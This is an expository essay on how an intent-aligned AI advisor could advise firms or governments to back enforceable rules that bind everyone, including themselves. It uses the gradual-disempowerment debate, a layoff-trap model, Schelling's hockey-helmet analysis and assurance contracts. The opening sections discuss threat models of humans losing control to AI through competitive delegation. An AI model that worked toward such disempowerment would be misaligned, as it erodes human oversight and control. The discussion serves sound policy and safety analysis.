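# Advising principals to support binding rules that constrain everyone, including themselves

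## The advisor, the principal and the problem of restraint

An advisor who recommends supporting a binding rule is asking a person, firm or government to back a limit on everyone in its position, including itself. A rule is binding when somebody can detect and punish breaches. Such advice is a topic in the study of collective action, and it now also comes up in the debate over AI systems as advisors. An advisor's principal is the person, firm or government whose interests the advisor serves. A lawyer's principal is the client, and a chief executive's principals are, at least formally, the shareholders. An AI system is intent-aligned when it tries to do what its principal wants. Such a system can still be wrong about the facts, and it need not put anyone else's interests ahead of its principal's.

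Much of the discussion of AI risk concerns an abrupt takeover by AI systems. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human work and judgement, without any AI revolt. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that civilisation may head for outcomes no one wants even if AI systems faithfully serve the people who operate them. In his account, Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and a state that can do without their work has less reason to share power with them. He expects competition to drive much of this change. Once a machine is the better surgeon,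 putting a human in charge of an operation looks irresponsible, however much everybody involved likes humans.

At each step of the process, somebody delegates work or a decision to an AI system, usually for a good reason.

### A freight broker that holds back

Freight brokerage provides a small-scale example of such a reason. Brokers find trucks for companies that have goods to ship, and much of the business starts with an emailed request for a price. At the American broker C.H. Robinson, customers could wait up to four hours for an employee to reach their email, according to the trade outlet Supply Chain Dive. After the company started using a language model for this work, FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson leveraging AI tools to answer email requests for quotes* gave an average reply time of two minutes and 13 seconds. By 2026 C.H. Robinson reported 32 seconds for a quote and 90 seconds for an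 order. Mark Albrecht, the company's vice president for AI, explained on Microsoft's website that speed matters to shippers because prices rise as available trucks run out, so a shipper with a fast quote is less likely to pay a premium.

If a smaller broker alone decides to keep a person reading every request and approving every price, its customers wait for hours, and some of them pay more for their trucks as a result. Presumably they leave, since a shipper in a hurry would have little reason to stay. This is an inference, because the figures come from C.H. Robinson and its staff, and none of them counts customers who left a slower rival. Automating the email replies removed a delay but very little human judgement, since Albrecht said that the employee had just passed along a price from the company's automatic pricing engine. C.H. Robinson's more recent list of tasks for its AI agents includes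 planning, matching freight to trucks and consolidating shipments, which involve rather more judgement. If the smaller broker asks an intent-aligned advisor whether to keep people in charge of all this, an honest advisor may well recommend against it.

Suppose every broker gets this answer and acts on it, although all of them would have preferred an industry in which people still made the decisions. They are in a social dilemma, where each does best by not restraining itself, yet all do worse than if all had restrained themselves. A broker that practised unilateral restraint, limiting its own conduct while its rivals remained free, would lose its customers and barely change the industry. So an honest advisor that cares only about this broker still tells it to delegate.

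*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a dilemma of this kind for layoffs. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving in labour costs, but the worker then has less to spend, which lowers the revenue of every firm in the sector equally. With N firms, the firm that automates bears only 1/N of that loss. In the simplest version, every task is equally easy to automate, and automating one saves the firm s and removes ℓ of demand from the sector. The firm therefore gains s − ℓ/N on each task it automates, whatever its rivals do. If that is positive, it automates everything. When all firms do so, each ends up with s − ℓ per task, a loss whenever ℓ is larger than s.

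In an invented example with ten firms, automating a task saves the firm that does it 60 but reduces total demand by 80, which costs every firm 8 in revenue. One firm's profit per task then changes as follows.

| | Nine rivals hold back | Nine rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm holds back | 0 | −72 |
| The firm automates | +52 | −20 |

The firm is better off by 52 if it automates, in either column. But all ten firms would prefer the 0 at the top left to the −20 at the bottom right.

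Every firm in the model can see exactly how layoffs reduce spending, and each automates anyway. This weakens the hope that good advice will solve the problem, because a good advisor mainly offers better forecasts, and here a better forecast doesn't change the firm's best move. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a structural vulnerability and do not claim that firms are already trapped. They accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new work fast enough. (If the lost wages are fully replaced, ℓ is zero and the dilemma disappears.) Their model also deals with lost sales, whereas gradual disempowerment is about lost control. The two share a pattern of incentives, in which one firm gains from delegating and most of the harm falls on others.

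### The argument from advice

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people with loyal AI advisors are unlikely to drift into disempowerment. In an online exchange about the gradual disempowerment thesis, he argued that people will train AI systems to give advice and ask them what is likely to happen under various governance structures, meaning arrangements for who or what controls a company or a state. He cannot believe that very powerful people would never ask. If the advisors expect a structure to end in total human disempowerment, he thinks people will do something else. The argument requires very little public spirit. Greenblatt expects self-interest to be enough, since shareholders do not want to lose their company, and board members and politicians do not want to lose their positions.

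Greenblatt's *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) describes what such advisors would do. They would invest a person's wealth as competitively as anyone else's. They would notice when shareholders were losing control of a company, or voters were losing control of a democracy. They would tell people when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, unless they had asked not to be told. Greenblatt thinks most of the concern would go away if everyone had an advisor like this early enough. He is unsure whether good advisors could arrive before much of the disempowerment had already happened, and he presents the post as quick guesses that took about an hour and a half.

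The argument is convincing when the person who asks for advice can act on it alone. A board might plan to hand its company to an AI system with a mission of its own, then learn from its advisor that the shareholders would never get the company back. The board can drop the plan without any competitor's agreement. But the freight broker will lose its customers if it alone keeps people working on quotes, even if its advisor can tell it precisely where the industry is going. Greenblatt acknowledges this difficulty in a parenthesis, where he writes that problems that require coordination to resolve "might not be like this".

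Greenblatt believes the parenthesis lets in little. He argued in the same exchange that if alignment is solved, staying in control requires giving up little, because an AI system can compete as hard as any other on its owners' behalf and still leave them the final say over how the resources are used in the long run. On that view, the broker could hand over its quotes and its planning and lose nothing that matters. He allowed that a world in which everyone seeks power separately could in principle leave everyone with next to nothing, but he had not seen a plausible case for it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another critical response to the thesis, extends the argument to coordination. It argues that the heads of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI to warn them if they wanted it. It adds that there are few of them to bring together, that they deal with one another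 repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep a bargain, and that governments can regulate companies. Duvenaud, Kulveit in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), and their co-author David Krueger doubt that advice will be enough.

The number of parties matters a lot, because a handful of presidents and chief executives can monitor one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider crowded markets, where a firm cannot observe how far its rivals have automated and no single firm does enough damage to be worth negotiating with. Repeated dealings also help less there, since automation is costly to reverse and later punishment does not undo it. Freight brokerage looks more like such a market than like a small group of leaders. The caveat therefore probably matters more for ordinary firms, where most of the delegating will take place, than for the few leaders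 whom *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* discusses.

### Advice on conduct and advice on rules

The broker asked its advisor what to do under the present rules. It could also have asked which rules it should want, and the answer may be quite different. To advise on conduct, the advisor takes the rivals' behaviour as given and compares the two entries in a single column of the table, where automating is better. To advise on rules, it compares the entry where all ten firms hold back with the entry where all ten automate, and holding back is better by 20 per task. A loyal advisor can therefore tell the firm to automate and, in the same conversation, to support a rule that would stop it from automating. The two recommendations are consistent, as were the choices of the economist Thomas Schelling's hockey players, who skated without helmets but would have voted to make them compulsory. An advisor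 that deals only with conduct gives its principal truthful advice but may still cost it 20 per task.

Greenblatt's proposals leave room for this kind of advice. He wants people to negotiate while they still have power, possibly with help from AI advisors, and he counts AI-enabled contracts and coordination among the things that would be good to have but are hard to advance at present. Where his caveat applies, his argument needs something like this advice, because an advisor that can foresee the bad outcome must also have something to recommend that its principal can do without unacceptable loss.

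A joint declaration of good intentions is not enough. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that in their game an agreement without enforcement does not restrain firms, since every signatory still gains by breaking it (by 52 per task, on the figures above). The advisor has to recommend something that changes what a firm gains by abandoning restraint. A law can do this with inspections and fines, or with a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the part of the demand loss that falls on the firm's rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example this comes to 72, which turns a gain of 52 into a loss of 20. Firms could also set an industry standard for themselves, say through a trade association that audits its members and expels those who cheat. The advisor might also propose a conditional commitment, which is a promise of restraint that takes effect only if certain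 named others make it too. The broker could sign an undertaking to keep people in charge of certain decisions from the day its nine main rivals have also signed, and go on automating until then. Once in force, the undertaking needs enforcement as much as a law does.

Some rules would do good, but a loyal advisor could not recommend them on its principal's behalf. If more of the displaced workers in the example found new jobs and the demand loss fell from 80 to 40, a firm would still gain by automating whatever its rivals did, but each firm would now be 20 better off than before when all ten automated. The workers would still have lost income, and a government might reasonably restrain automation for their sake, but it would do so at the firms' expense. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make the same distinction in their analysis of excess automation. Even a planner who cared only about profits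 would want to remove some of the excess. A planner who also gave weight to the workers would go further, and that further restraint would reduce the firms' profits.

An advisor can recommend the profit-restoring limit to a firm because it serves the firm's own interest. Recommending a stricter limit means asking the firm to sacrifice profit. The firm may be willing to do that, and its interests may also extend beyond profit. For example, an owner who wants people to keep running the business has an interest in human control that isn't reflected in its profits. But that interest has to be the owner's own. If the advisor wants the public to benefit and presents this as a gain to the principal, it is no longer a loyal advisor, even if the rule is a good one.

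## Working out whether the principal gains from a rule that binds everyone

Before recommending a rule, an advisor has to work out whether its principal would be better off if the rule bound everyone. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts with an ice hockey accident and gives a method for working this out that needs little more than two lines on a graph.

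### The helmet and the helmet rule

In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Newsweek reported that players still wouldn't choose to wear helmets, some out of vanity, some because they believed a helmet would make them play worse, and some because they feared ridicule. One player said that it was foolish to play without a helmet and that he did it because the others did. If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he announced he would wear a helmet from then on, but Schelling noted that the games on Boston television showed he didn't.

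In *Hockey No Game for Sissies* (February 1971), Abramson counted about 20 National Hockey League (NHL) players, excluding goalkeepers, who wore helmets voluntarily. Alan Eagleson, the director of the players' union, told him that a compulsory rule would put nobody at a disadvantage and that the great majority would accept it.

A player who takes off his helmet makes that choice only for himself, and he may see and hear a little better than his opponents. If a rule makes everyone wear one, his opponents lose the same bit of sight and hearing as he does, so he is safer without being at a disadvantage. An advisor therefore can't infer from a principal's unrestrained conduct that the principal wouldn't benefit from a rule that restrains everyone.

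Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, applied the same reasoning to wages in a 2005 column in the Taipei Times. If a worker takes a risky job at $1,000 over a safer one at $900, economists usually conclude that the extra safety is worth less than $100 to him. Frank replied that the worker may need the extra $100 to compete with other families for houses near good schools, and might gladly give it up if they did the same.

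Frank also claimed that hockey players "invariably" skate without helmets when left to themselves, yet almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. The first claim is wrong for the years just before the NHL had a rule. *Waiving Off Safety* (Hockey Blog in Canada, 2020) quotes a joint statement by the league and the union that 70 per cent of players wore helmets in the 1978–79 season. Frank named no ballot to support the second claim, and neither *Waiving Off Safety* nor *Helmet Holdouts* (Barry, 2019) mentions one in its account of how the rule came about. Opinion in 1979 was divided at best. *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* (Gray) quotes the Chicago player Doug Wilson, who thought he played better without a helmet, and the coach Don Cherry, who predicted that helmets would lead to more stick play.

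The vote on visors, the clear shields that protect a player's eyes, is better documented. The union surveyed its members in 2013, and NBC Sports' *NHL makes visors mandatory for new players* reported a "clear majority" for a rule, though the union's spokesman would not give the figure. Phanatic Magazine (2013) reported that only 30 per cent had wanted such a rule four years earlier, and that roughly 73 per cent of players already wore some facial protection. But the NHLPA's *Players one step closer to approving grandfather use of visors* described the proposal as requiring visors only for players with fewer than 25 NHL games, so most of the members who supported it were presumably voting for a rule that would not bind them.

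The helmet rule had the same exemption. In August 1979 the NHL required helmets for players who had signed their first professional contract after 1 June of that year. Players with older contracts could sign a waiver and keep playing without one. The last player to do so, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. So the league never adopted quite the rule that Newsweek's player had in mind, which would have made him and his fellow players wear helmets. Hockey shows why someone might want a rule that binds them too, but it is weak evidence that people vote for one.

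### Schelling's conditions and the number k

A social dilemma between two people is known as a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling extended it to any number of people. His many-person version has four conditions, given here with "restraint" for the choice that each person would rather avoid:

1. There are n people, and each has the same two options with the same payoffs.
2. Each has one option that is better whatever the others do, and it is the same option for everybody. (The other option, restraint, is then "dominated".)
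3. Whichever option a person takes, he is better off the more of the others restrain themselves.
4. There is a number k, greater than 1, such that k or more restrainers are better off than if nobody had restrained, while fewer than k are not.

Schelling drew these conditions as two curves, with the number of other people who restrain themselves on the horizontal axis and what one person receives on the vertical axis. The upper curve is for a person who stays free and the lower one is for a person who restrains himself. Both rise to the right because everyone benefits from other people's restraint, and they never cross because staying free is always better for the individual. The height of the upper curve at its left end is what everybody gets when nobody restrains himself. The lower curve starts below that level, and the point where it rises above it gives k.

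The number k is the size of the minimum viable coalition. Its members gain by joining, though they resent the people outside, who gain even more. If k equals n, an agreement is worth signing only if everybody signs it.

Suppose ten firms each choose whether to keep people in charge of a certain kind of decision. Each firm that does so raises every firm's profit by 2, including its own, perhaps because customers come to trust the whole trade more, but the restraint costs it 8. If r firms restrain themselves, profit changes by 2r − 8 for each of them and by 2r for each of the others.

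A firm that restrains itself alone pays 8, gets 2 back and ends at −6. Restraint leaves a firm 6 worse off than staying free, however many others hold back. But if all ten restrain themselves, each ends at 12. Four restrained firms break even and five gain 2 each, so k is 5. Any one of those five could still add 6 to its profits by quitting, so the group needs penalties or something else to keep members from leaving.

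### Whether restraint is really dominated

The example assumes that restraint costs a firm more than it returns. An advisor has to check this, because the same assumption seems to have stopped being true of hockey helmets. About 20 players wore helmets in 1971, and 70 per cent of the league wore them eight seasons later, before any rule required them. Helmets had improved in the meantime, and Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet* mentions better ventilation, comfort and visibility.

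The Hockey News' *The NHL's Five Most Memorable Gimmicks from the 1990s* recounts that the league made helmets optional again for the 1992–93 season, hoping that television viewers would recognise the players. Only five players went bareheaded all season, according to Puck Junk's *Greg Smyth Was One of Hockey’s Last Helmetless Players* (2018), and all five were veterans exempt from the 1979 rule. Greg Smyth, a newer player, recalled to Barry that he went without a helmet for about ten games and then put it back on. If players had still been better off bareheaded whatever others did, many more should have tried it. Habit may partly explain why they didn't, since by then most had played their whole careers in helmets.

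Schelling distinguished the prisoner's dilemma from situations in which the better outcome sustains itself once people reach it. In these situations, nobody wants to be the first to change, but once enough people have changed, nobody wants to go back. Helmets may have been like this for many players, especially those who mainly objected to how they would look. Schelling pointed out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may seem cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. In such cases a rule can work by getting everyone to change at once. It needs little enforcement afterwards, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma the temptation to break the rule never goes away.

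The freight broker's advisor should ask whether some shippers would pay extra to have a person take responsibility for the price. If enough would, the broker can keep its people without a rule, and campaigning for one would waste money.

The advisor should also check that universal restraint does what its supporters expect. Brad Marsh, one of the last players to go without a helmet, told Barry that he had never taken so many elbows and high sticks as in the months when a concussion made him wear one. Harold Snepsts, who also played bareheaded, had noticed players' sticks coming up as visors spread. Both were defending their own choice to play without a helmet, and neither offered injury figures. But if they were right, each player's protection made his opponents more careless, which removed part of the benefit of a helmet rule. In the ten-firm example, a similar effect would mean that each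 restraint adds less than 2, or even a negative amount.

### What happens without a rule

The figure of 12 for universal restraint is a gain over 0, which is what each firm gets when no firm restrains itself. The principal's real alternative may be better or worse than 0. In the earlier layoffs example, the alternative was a loss of 20 per task, and an advisor that compared the rule with today's profits would have seen no gain.

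Having no rule can also be better for the principal than it looks, because other firms may restrain themselves anyway. Suppose five of the ten firms have already committed themselves. Each of the five outsiders receives 10 without doing anything. If all five joined, they would receive 12 each, so a rule would now gain them only 2 each instead of 12. If six firms had committed themselves, the outsiders would already receive 12 each and would gain nothing from a rule. With seven committed, the three outsiders would receive 14 each and would lose by joining, even if all three joined together. Schelling pointed out that a coalition that exceeds k by too much can leave the remaining people with no reason to form one of their own.

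This makes a loyal advisor's recommendation depend on timing. A firm that should support a universal rule before anyone has committed may do better to stay out once seven rivals have bound themselves, because it would then benefit from their restraint. But Schelling noted that a coalition can bring outsiders in by threatening to disband, if the outsiders believe the threat.

### How wide the rule reaches

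A rule seldom binds every relevant competitor, and the share it does bind, its coverage, matters much more in some trades than in others. Schelling gives two extreme cases. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to make each share affordable, and they lose nothing when other ships use the light for free. But when whalers agree to limit their catch to preserve the whales, whether they gain depends on how many others stay outside the agreement. If there is enough unrestricted whaling, the whalers who limit their catch can't gain from doing so, however many of them there are.

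He also gave a case in between. A harbour gets congested when more than 40 vessels are out at once, so some of the owners agree to sail only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 can prevent congestion by agreeing to this, since they have 30 vessels out at a time and the other ten owners bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them have to take part, because a third of 120 is already 40.

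So far the ten firms have been like the lighthouse builders, because an unbound rival didn't contribute but did no damage either. Now suppose that each unbound rival also takes business worth 5 from every bound firm. A bound firm then ends with 2r − 8 − 5(10 − r), or 7r − 58.

| Firms bound | A free firm | A bound firm, if free rivals do it no harm | A bound firm, if each free rival costs it 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
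| 1 | 2 | −6 | −51 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | −30 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | −23 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | −2 |
| 9 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | – | 12 | 12 |

k rises from 5 to 9. A rule that binds eight of the ten firms leaves each bound firm 8 better off in the milder case and 2 worse off in the harsher one. An advisor that knew only the value of universal restraint, which is 12 in both cases, could not tell them apart.

The last column is reassuring in one respect. A firm that restrains itself while all its rivals are free gives up 51. When the other nine are already bound, a firm that joins them gives up only 6, because it has 12 inside and would have 18 outside. A nearly complete rule therefore needs a much smaller penalty to keep firms complying than one that leaves many firms free. Schelling drew curves of this kind, which come closer together towards the right, and others that spread apart. Whaling can produce curves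 that spread apart, since an outsider catches more whales the more the others hold back.

Freight brokerage probably resembles the harsher case, since impatient shippers can turn to any broker the rule doesn't bind. The advisor also has to consider future competitors. Schelling gave the example of a toll road with an unlimited supply of waiting drivers, where no amount of restraint by the current drivers will reduce congestion. If a rule made existing brokers slower or more expensive, companies it didn't bind would have more reason to enter the business.

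### Absolute and relative position

So far, each of the ten firms has cared only about its own profit, but a principal may also care about its place among its rivals. Each firm's profit is 0 when none of them restrains itself and 12 when all of them do, so a firm that wanted only to be ahead of the others would gain nothing from universal restraint. It would lose under a partial rule that bound it, because at every level of coverage a free firm has at least 8 more than a bound one.

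Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, finds the best case for rules where people compete for position. He uses two thought experiments to explain why. In the first, people choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most say they would take the smaller house. In the second, they choose between four weeks of holiday where others have six, and two weeks where others have one. Most say they would take the four weeks. Frank calls housing a positional good, because its value depends heavily on what others have, and holidays a nonpositional one. He expects people to work too long for houses that leave them no further ahead of others, and to give up leisure they would have enjoyed however much others had.

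The waste arises because people care more about their rank in one good than in the other. Frank compares it to an arms race, in which a nation minds having fewer weapons than its rival more than it minds consuming less. If it cared equally about its rank in both, there would be no arms race, because the attraction of having more weapons than the rival would be exactly offset by the pain of being poorer. A universal limit therefore helps when people compete for rank by sacrificing something they value for its own sake. In hockey, only one team can win, but a fractured skull is just as bad whoever else has one. In *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply to ...*, part of a later exchange with the economist David Friedman, Frank agreed that the demand for health and safety is among the least positional of all.

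The broker's advisor can sort its principal's interests in the same way. Quoting a price within 32 seconds wins a load largely because other brokers take longer. If every broker took an hour, each would probably keep about the same share of the business. Having people run the company is worth as much to the owner when people run his rivals' companies too. The rule helps him on both counts. Speed also has some absolute value, since trucks get more expensive while a shipper waits, and the rule would not make up for that loss for anyone.

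Economists disagree about how far Frank's account reaches. Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, recorded Schelling's view that Frank "overdoes it" when writing about Americans who spend to keep up with their neighbours. Kashdan and Klein, in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional goods are scarce but think Frank exaggerates the need for government. They doubt, among other things, that leisure is much less positional than the things he wants to tax, and that voluntary arrangements fail as often as he assumes. The spread of helmets before 1979 supports their view. Their objections are strongest against a tax on a whole population, because the government has to guess people's preferences, whereas an advisor can ask its one principal which of its goals depend on beating others.

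### Leaders, laggards and a principal that expects to win

Schelling's four conditions give everyone the same payoffs, which real competitors seldom have. Near the end of the paper, he diagrams cases where payoffs differ. In one, restraint burdens some people much more than others. A coalition of up to 90 per cent of the population can leave every member better off, but the 10 per cent with the heaviest burdens would lose by joining. In another, people differ in how much they benefit from the restraint of others. The total gain is largest when everyone joins, but the 20 per cent who benefit least end up worse off unless the rest share some of their gains.

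Schelling does not discuss leaders in a race, but a leader can easily be one of the people with high costs, because it gives up its lead as well as bearing the ordinary cost of restraint. Suppose restraint costs the leader 25 and still costs each of the other nine firms 8. A universal rule gives the leader 20, so it ends at −5, and its loyal advisor should oppose the rule unless the leader is paid at least 5. The other nine each gain 12, so they could cover that payment by giving up less than 1 each.

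The leader will join for 5 only if there will be no rule without it. If the other nine firms would go ahead on their own, the leader can stay unbound and gain 18, so they would have to pay it 23 to join. If unbound rivals do no harm, the leader's entry is worth 2 to each of the nine, or 18 in total, which is less than the 23, so they should leave it out. If a bound firm loses 5 to each unbound rival, the leader's entry is worth 7 to each of the nine, or 63 in total, and they can afford to pay the 23.

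A laggard is often in the opposite position. If restraint costs it only 3, because it has little to give up, it ends with a profit of 17 under a universal rule, ahead of the nine rivals that used to be level with it or in front. It gains in both profit and rank, so its advisor can easily make the case for the rule. But a firm that is catching up quickly may lose more from a rule than its present position suggests, if the rule ends the competition before it has caught up.

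Some principals will say they expect to win the race and would rather have no rule. This can be rational. Suppose ten firms are racing. Without a rule, the winner ends up 100 better off than today and each loser 20 worse off. With a rule that binds everyone, each firm ends up 12 better off. For a firm whose chance of winning is p, the expected gain from the race is 100p − 20(1 − p), which exceeds 12 only if p is greater than about 27 per cent. If the firms are evenly matched, each has a 10 per cent chance of winning and an expected loss of 8, so all ten should want the rule.

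Several firms can believe their chance of winning is above 27 per cent, but at most three can be right, because the ten firms' chances add up to 100 per cent. An advisor that is honest about the odds can therefore persuade a principal to support a rule even where it could not persuade them to hold back alone. The advisor should also examine what the principal would win. An owner who expects to win by permanently handing over decisions may be counting as a gain a company he will no longer control.

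If the principal does have a 50 per cent chance of winning, the race is worth 40 to it, and a loyal advisor has to say so. Each rival, with a chance of about 6 per cent, would expect to lose 13. Together the rivals would gain about 228 from the rule, so they could easily compensate the leader for the 28 it would give up. The rule is easier to arrange before anyone knows who is ahead, because no firm has to be compensated then.

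An exemption can take the place of a payment, and the NHL used one in 1979 for the players who had the most reason to object. Whether the others can accept an exemption again depends on how much an exempt rival harms them. In the ten-firm example, exempting the leader leaves the other nine with 10 each in the milder case and 5 each in the harsher one, instead of the 12 they could have had. A veteran without a helmet had little advantage over a newcomer with one, perhaps a slightly better view of the puck, so the league could wait nearly two decades for the last exempt player to retire.

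## Writing a commitment that takes effect only if others join

In the ten-firm example, each firm gains 12 if all ten restrain themselves, but a firm that restrains itself alone loses 6. A conditional commitment removes that risk because it binds nobody until enough rivals have signed.

### The terms

Suppose the freight broker and its nine main rivals want people to keep making the important decisions. The drafter has to name an act that an outsider can check, such as having an employee with the power and the time to refuse make the final decision on every contract above a certain value. A promise of "human oversight" would achieve little, because a broker could keep it by paying one employee to approve a thousand AI decisions an hour. The text should also list the ten companies and their subsidiaries, so that nobody can move the work to an affiliate, and state how many must sign. A deadline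 for reaching that number is useful too, because without one a firm that signed this year might become bound in five years, when its business has changed.

The threshold determines only whether the commitment starts. Once all ten firms are bound, a firm that secretly breaks its promise gets 18 instead of 12, so the others need proof of compliance and a penalty for breaches. An auditor might check a sample of decisions each quarter. The penalty has to exceed the 6 that a cheat gains if the auditor catches every breach, or 12 if the auditor catches only half of them. Firms could pay the penalty into escrow when they sign, so that nobody has to sue for it.

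Firms will also want to be able to leave. One option is to let a firm leave on a year's notice, and to release everybody if departures take the membership below the threshold. When membership is exactly at the threshold, the release rule gives each firm a reason to stay. In the earlier coalition of five, each member made a profit of 2 and could raise it to 8 by quitting, as long as the other four kept to the commitment. If its departure releases them, its profit falls to 0.

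### Ten signatures or five

With a threshold of ten, signing can't leave a firm worse off than refusing, if the firm gains from universal restraint and the penalties work. If all nine rivals sign, it gets 12 by signing and 0 by refusing. If even one rival refuses, the agreement is blocked for everyone, and the firm gets 0 whether or not it signs.

With a threshold of five, six firms would have to refuse before the commitment failed. But signers get 2 each and outsiders get 10, so each firm hopes that others will sign. A firm that expects exactly four others to sign should join them, because it gets 2 if it signs and 0 if it doesn't. If it expects five others to sign, it should stay out. There are 252 possible groups of five, and every firm would prefer one that it isn't in.

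The table adds the chance of success if each firm has a 90 per cent chance of signing, independently of the others. (In practice firms would be more willing to sign at ten, where they can't benefit from staying out.)

| Signatures required | Each signer's profit, if exactly that many sign | Each outsider's profit | Chance of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 93% |
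| 9 | 10 | 18 | 74% |
| 10 | 12 | – | 35% |

These profits hold only if unbound rivals do no harm. If each one costs a bound firm 5, a commitment that takes effect with five signatures leaves each signer with a loss of 23. An advisor should therefore work out k, the size of the minimum viable coalition, before discussing the threshold. With that harm included, k is nine, and the principal shouldn't sign anything that could bind it with fewer than nine signers.

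### Paying firms to sign

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguished two reasons people refuse to contribute. In his example, a town needs a dike six feet high, and a lower one is useless. A resident who helps to build it gains 900 if the others help too and loses 100 if they don't. A resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950. He may stay at home because he fears wasting his effort or because he hopes the others will build the dike without him.

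The mayor can remove the fear by promising that work will begin only if enough people turn up. This is an assurance contract, which crowdfunding sites also use when they refund backers of a project that misses its target. To remove the hope as well, the mayor has to announce that work will begin only if everyone in town agrees to help.

Even then, the residents may all stay at home. A resident who expects even one neighbour to refuse gains nothing by agreeing, and he won't bother if it means walking to the town hall. If everyone expects a refusal, nobody goes, and their expectations prove correct.

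Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays everyone who signed if too few people sign. With ten firms, the organiser could promise to pay 1 to each firm that signs if fewer than ten do. A firm that signs then gets 1 if the commitment fails and 12 if it succeeds, so signing is the better choice whatever the others do. All ten sign, and the organiser pays nothing. The organiser could also charge each firm a fee of just under 12 when the commitment takes effect, though Tabarrok expects competition among organisers to push fees down to cost.

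This works so well only if the contract requires everyone to sign and everyone gains from it. If only five of the ten firms must sign, Tabarrok's analysis predicts that the bonus will get exactly five to do so, and the other five will get 10 each at the signers' expense. Unequal costs can stop the contract from taking effect at all. The leader in the earlier example would end at −5 under universal restraint, so it refuses to sign, and the organiser owes the other nine firms 1 each.

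Tabarrok also considered the case where people don't reveal how much they value the good. If those values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the organiser earns most by requiring about half of a large population to sign. The contract then fails half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some floor. Ten known competitors are an easier case, since an organiser can study each one's business before promising a bonus.

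In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with two colleagues. That is encouraging, but he is judging his own invention, and laboratory subjects have far less at stake than a company deciding how to run its business.

### Whether nine firms would really give up

A threshold of ten has another weakness. If one firm refuses, the other nine could sign a new text with a threshold of nine. They would gain 10 each and the holdout would get 18. Any firm that foresees this has a good reason to refuse the first text.

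This problem is central to the economist Scott Barrett's work on participation in environmental treaties. No court can force a country to join a treaty, so he looked for treaties that members have no reason to leave, backed by threats they would carry out. He found that such treaties tend to attract few members when there are many countries and cooperation would achieve a lot. Those with many members tend to add little to what the members would have done anyway.

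The same reasoning applies to the ten firms. If some refuse, the remaining firms still gain by going ahead as long as there are at least five of them. If one of the last five refuses, the other four only break even, so they have no reason to continue and their threat to give up is believable. Although all ten firms would prefer universal restraint, the agreement may shrink to five members with a payoff of 2 each.

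Fierce competition makes the threat more believable. If each unbound rival lowers a bound firm's payoff by 5, nine firms can go ahead without the tenth and still gain 5 each, but eight would lose 2 each and have to stop. At most one firm can safely hold out. So the broker, whose customers can easily go elsewhere, may find it easier to demand nearly full participation than a firm whose unbound rivals merely free-ride. The firms could also make the original threshold costly to abandon, for example by agreeing to forfeit a deposit if they sign a weaker version within three years.

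Thresholds work much better when each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) describes ten players who each get 4 if they stay out, or 1 for every other member if they join. Nobody wants to join first, but once five have joined, each of the others gets at least 5 by following, so they all do. A commitment with a threshold of five would therefore bring in all ten. Among the ten firms, membership would stop at five, because a firm is always 6 better off outside. Heal and Kunreuther cite evidence of a cascade like the players' in ratifications of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

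They also vary the example so that player 1 gets 0.91 for carrying on, player 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. Only player 10 can start the cascade by itself. When it joins, player 1 follows, then player 2, and eventually everyone else. Each player ends with 9, so all gain except player 10, which loses 0.1. In such a case, the advisor should begin with the party that has the most to lose and ask the others to compensate it, which here would cost them almost nothing.

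### Letting each party choose its own number

Each firm could name its own threshold instead of arguing over a single one. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, studied a scheme in which each person sends a message of the form "I am willing to contribute if at least k people contribute in total." Sending the message carries no risk if the person chooses k carefully. Among the ten firms, where unbound rivals do no harm, a firm that names five always ends up with at least 2 if it contributes.

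Suppose the organiser puts into effect the largest set of pledges whose conditions are all met. Five firms have named five and get 2 each, while the other five stay out and get 10 each. An outsider can name ten at no risk. If all five outsiders do this, all ten firms restrain themselves and each gets 12. This arrangement is stable. A firm that named ten would get only 10 by withdrawing, because the five that named five would still restrain themselves. If a firm that named five withdrew, no condition would be met and it would get 0.

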